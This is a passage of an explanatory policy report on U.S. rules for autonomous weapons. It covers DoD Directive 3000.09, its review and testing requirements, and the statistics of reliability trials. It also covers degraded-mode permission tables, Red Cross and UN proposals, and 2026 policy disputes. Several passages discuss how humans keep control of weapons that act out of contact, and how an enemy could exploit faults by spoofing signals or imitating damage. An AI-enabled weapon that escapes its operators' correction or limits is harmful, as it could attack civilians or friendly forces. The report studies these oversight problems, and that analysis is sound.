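The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) no longer contains the sentence, but two other provisions partly serve the same purpose. The first exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from senior review only if it has no mode in which its designers intend it to act autonomously. A drone designed to start choosing targets when its link fails has such a mode, so it needs the review. The second requires every weapon to complete its attacks within a time, an area and other limits that match what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator.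 A drone without a link can't get that input, so it must stop. The 2012 version of this provision mentioned time but not area.

So a lost link no longer triggers a specific ban. If officials have approved a mode in which the drone picks its own targets, it may keep searching within its limits after jamming cuts it off. This allows more resilient weapons, but someone who has read only the public policy can no longer rule out any of the four responses.

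The 2023 text addresses the trade-off most directly in its definition of failure, which lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes. Minimising failure means reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels "while meeting mission objectives", rather than getting the risk as low as possible by never attacking.

### Who selected the target

The directive classes a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself once activated. This includes operator-supervised weapons, which a person can override. A weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator selects the targets, even if software finds and ranks them, decides when to fire and steers the weapon to impact.

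An operator may select a group of targets, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a whole class, such as every tank of a certain model. If a formation has eight tanks and a semi-autonomous drone is equally likely to attack any of them, the operator has 3 bits of uncertainty about which one it will attack. The uncertainty is the same for an autonomous drone searching an area with eight equally likely targets. Whether a weapon is classed as semi-autonomous or autonomous is therefore a better guide to who chose the target than to how predictable the attack is.

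The directive does not cover weapons that an operator guides by hand, for example through a wire. A drone on a fibre-optic cable appears to fit that description as long as a pilot steers it all the way.

Some autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review. Most of these are operator-supervised defences against sudden or massed attacks, and they may engage only materiel (equipment, not people). The 2012 exemption covered the defence of crewed bases and platforms, and the 2023 text extended it to the defence of uncrewed vehicles. Patriot's automatic mode would probably qualify when it protects a base, although a battery in that mode shot down an F/A-18 in 2003. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's testing requirements.

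### Approval before development and before fielding

The directive requires extra scrutiny for some weapons but bans no type of weapon, although many people inside and outside the Pentagon believe it does, according to Lawfare. An autonomous weapon without an exemption needs approval twice. Before formal development, the reviewers are the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering.

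The reviewers check that the design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", accounts for risks to non-targets, and can keep attacks within the intended limits. Before the military fields the weapon, they also need evidence that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures have changed so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. This works reasonably well for software released in numbered versions. If a weapon kept learning in service, someone would have to decide when it had changed enough to need new approval, and the directive provides no measure for that.

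The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The military would have an obvious reason to ask for a waiver in a war with heavy jamming, but that is also when a weapon is most likely to have to act out of contact.

It is hard to tell how strict the review is in practice. Breaking Defense reports that the 2023 rewrite gave officials a flowchart and a working group to guide them through it, but imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the department said little in reply to months of questions about how officials were applying the new text. Human Rights Watch (2023) considered the rewrite an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks, and not radically different from the 2012 policy.

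### Working "as anticipated"

Both versions of the directive require weapons to function "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". This requires predictability but does not specify who must be able to predict the weapon's behavior. Other provisions indicate that operators and commanders should, since their training must cover how the weapon behaves under enemy action. Since 2023, the directive has also suggested that displays clearly show which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. Such a display might have warned the Patriot tactical director in 2003 that a launcher would fire as soon as it was ready.

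Under the 2012 text, testing and training would "ensure" that weapons worked as anticipated. The more cautious 2023 text requires "sufficient confidence", and only against realistic and practicable countermeasures. The new wording is more honest, because no test can guarantee how a weapon will perform against an enemy who is trying to do something unexpected. But it leaves officials to decide how much confidence is sufficient.

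The Pentagon divides the testing into two main kinds. In developmental testing, which its 2025 guidebook covers, engineers look for faults while they can still change the design. In operational testing, military users try the system in realistic conditions. *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on 9 December 2024, assigns responsibilities and sets procedures for operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Live-fire tests examine what weapons do to their targets and how well systems survive being hit. They matter particularly for resilient machines, which may respond to damage by changing what they do.

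Operational tests are necessary because a weapon can perform badly even when its components test well. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) warns that technical measures of a component or system may not correlate directly with its operational performance. For example, a program may recognise 99% of tanks in a set of photographs but far fewer through a dirty lens on a diving drone. CNAS also recommends adapting test safety rules to uncrewed systems, whose failures pose a different risk to human lives. Testers could then try more dangerous conditions, such as cutting the communications link during an attack run, without risking a pilot.

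### What 300 successful trials can show

Suppose a weapon has the same probability p of failing in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

At 95% confidence, testers can rule out any value of p that would make this chance less than 5%. For 300 trials, the limit is the value that satisfies

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.01.

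So 300 trials without a failure support a failure rate below about 1%. When the number of trials, n, is large, this limit is close to 3/n, the rule of thumb used earlier for Patriot and the X-62A. One failure in the 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

The result applies only to conditions like those in the trials. If 270 of the 300 flights had a working link and 30 had a jammed one, only the 30 are evidence about jamming, and they can show only that the failure rate is below about 10%. That is the relevant figure if an enemy jams every flight. The trials must also be independent. Flying over the same hill 300 times on one afternoon gives very little evidence about fog, snow or cities.

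Testers also cannot try every condition, because, as the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office acknowledged in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Test & Evaluation* (2022), the complexity is too great. The directive uses the term "operating state" for the status of a system at a given moment. A weapon with ten components, each either working or degraded, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such states. Running 300 trials in each would take 307,200 trials, without varying the weather, the target or the enemy. Testers would also have to consider more than a million possible moves from one state to another. The states of an adaptive controller like the X-15's cannot all be listed, because its gains vary continuously.

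An enemy makes these gaps more dangerous. Suppose a weapon always fails in one of 1,000 equally common conditions and works perfectly in the rest. Its average failure rate is 0.1%, and the chance that 300 random trials miss the fault is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%. In peacetime the fault would rarely matter. But an enemy who discovers the fault can create that condition every time, raising the failure rate to 100%.

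Changes to the software weaken the evidence further, because the 300 trials strictly support a claim only about the version that flew. Repeating them for a weapon updated every week would take 15,600 trials a year. The directive instead requires testers to confirm that an update has not degraded critical safety features, preferably with automated tools such as simulation, and to identify any new operating states. The 2012 text required further tests of every new state. Since 2023, the directive has called for such tests as the Pentagon's director of operational testing directs.

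The directive also requires tests to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's AI with new data. Reprogramming helps a force respond to a new decoy or jammer, but each change makes earlier tests of the weapon less relevant.

### Testing what a damaged weapon may do

Testers can make the problem smaller by checking which actions a weapon is permitted as its condition gets worse, separately from how well it performs them. Suppose the weapon's radio link, navigation and target camera can each work or fail, which gives eight conditions. For each condition, its designers decide whether it may return, loiter, attack the chosen target or look for a new one. That makes only 32 permissions to check. Part of such a table, invented for illustration, might look like this:

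| Condition | Attack the chosen target | Look for a new target |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works | Yes | Only with the operator's approval |
| Link lost | Yes, until a set time | No |
| Link and navigation lost | Only if the camera still holds the target | No |
| Link and camera lost | No | No |

The more damage the drone takes, the less the table permits it to do. A simple program could enforce the table regardless of the complex software's output, much as run-time assurance keeps an aircraft from flying into the ground. Engineers could test that program in all eight conditions. The operator still couldn't predict the drone's path, but would know that a drone without a link was not choosing new targets.

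However, the weapon has to detect its own condition correctly. A false satellite signal can make faulty navigation appear to be working. Electrical noise caused a similar error in the X-15-3's controller. An enemy who learned the table could also imitate damage. For example, if the weapon always ends its attack when its camera is blinded, a bright enough light would protect the target. The table also provides no way to check that the "chosen target" in the camera is the one the operator chose.

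### Ban unpredictable weapons, or accept some risk?

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, has called since 2021 for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, which it defines as those designed or used in a way that prevents people from sufficiently understanding, predicting and explaining their effects. It also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and to limit what types of target the rest can be used against, where, for how long and at what scale.

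The argument is that an attacker has to distinguish soldiers from civilians and judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, and can't do either without knowing what the weapon will attack. This is persuasive for a drone loose over a city but weaker for a closely watched trench, where soldiers can predict the effects well even if they can't predict which end of the trench the drone will hit. The Red Cross formula allows for this difference by covering how a force uses a weapon as well as how engineers designed it. But that makes the ban hard to enforce at the factory, since the same drone could be lawful in one place and unlawful in another.

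The military objection to strict limits is that they would sacrifice resilience where armies need it most. In War on the Rocks, a former official whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive argues that the war in Ukraine showed AI-enabled weapons to be both useful and necessary, because electronic warfare can disrupt remotely piloted ones. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, calls the link to an operator the critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems. It adds that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia learns from every engagement.

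Neither version of the directive requires every drone to stop when it loses contact, though these arguments would be strong against such a rule. A drone can navigate without satellites, stay locked on to its target through jamming and finish the attack its operator ordered, all without choosing a target itself. The case for letting it choose rests on the remaining situations, mainly those involving mobile targets that nobody can find before the link fails. Letting it choose has a real military benefit in those situations, but they are also where the operator knows least about what the drone will find.

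### The 2026 dispute over definitions

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that. As of early December, the 2023 text still appeared to be the latest public version.

The memorandum requires military AI to be robust and controllable, among other things. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions, and controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Jamming can force a choice between the two. A drone that continues its attack out of contact may be robust, but nobody can correct it, and one that breaks off the attack has failed to maintain its performance. The memorandum doesn't rank these aims, so the new directive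 will have to rank them.

In a letter to the defense secretary a week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a hasty update could compress testing and lead to attacks on friendly forces or civilians. The letter raises the possibility that an enemy might manipulate an American weapon into causing such an incident so that the host country would restrict American bases or flights. To do this, the enemy would only need to find one condition in which the weapon attacks the wrong target.

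Congress may settle some of these questions. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a Senate committee's draft defence bill would write the review process into law and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. That record would help testers, because near misses are much more common than accidents. The draft would also require ways to intervene or terminate an attack, and fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control. A strict reading of this could rule out any drone that attacks beyond radio range, though a looser one might accept a timer that ends the attack automatically. The bill relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to check that weapons function as anticipated, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

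Officials have to agree on what an autonomous weapon is before any of these rules can apply. Bondar and Mande argue that people still picture a drone or missile, when the decision to strike increasingly comes from software that combines sensor data and assigns targets to many weapons. They want the definition to cover any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including software that only commands other weapons. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) prefers updating the existing definitions.

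There is a good case for the smaller change. The 2023 directive defines an operator as a person, so an operator has not selected a target that software chose and no person approved. A drone sent to attack such a target should already count as part of an autonomous weapon system. Spelling this out would still be useful, because otherwise a manufacturer could submit each drone for approval as semi-autonomous and leave out the software that directs them all. A wider definition would not help where a person approves a long list of targets without time to check them. Those targets would legally count as human choices, though the person might know no more about them than the Patriot crew knew about the Tornado.

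Even *Defining Autonomy* uses its terms inconsistently. It states that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, but later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The terms also affect contracts. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic in early 2026, after the company refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. Whether such a safeguard covers a drone that finishes its attack under jamming depends on how "fully autonomous" is defined.

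The reviewers may soon have many more weapons to consider. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon wants to put its scattered drone efforts under a single command that would begin operating by 1 October 2027.

### The UN talks

Governments have disagreed about similar terms at the United Nations. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), however, finds that the Pentagon, the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch all use variants of the "select and engage" definition. That definition also covers weapons that armed forces have used for decades, so agreeing on it doesn't settle which weapons to restrict.

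Human control has been just as contentious. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that 42 states endorsed "meaningful human control" in a joint statement to the UN's expert group in September 2025, while American policy refers to appropriate human judgment. An essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) calls "meaningful" too vague and suggests "mindful", to stress deliberate, conscious judgment. Neither word specifies what should happen when the link fails. An operator who sets a target, an area and a deadline before launch still has control during jamming if control includes decisions made in advance, but not if it requires the ability to intervene at any moment.

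On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules. The United States has generally preferred nonbinding commitments, so a binding treaty is far from certain.

Drafts that the expert group discussed before the decision dealt with predictability mainly in terms of a weapon's effects. They would rule out weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and control as the law of war requires. This standard is easier to meet than one that requires people to predict every action. A drone could pass even if it might take any of ten routes to a tank, but it might fail if it attacked whatever it found, even if it always flew the same route.

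A test based on effects is harder to apply to a weapon that changes after deployment. The Red Cross has singled out software that keeps learning in use as a source of unpredictability, because a legal review examines the weapon as it was when reviewed. Negotiators could require a new review after any significant change, as the Pentagon's directive does, but they would need to define "significant" for software that changes a little on every flight. They could also require weapons to stop learning before deployment, but that would make the weapons less adaptable, as with frozen agents in fighters.
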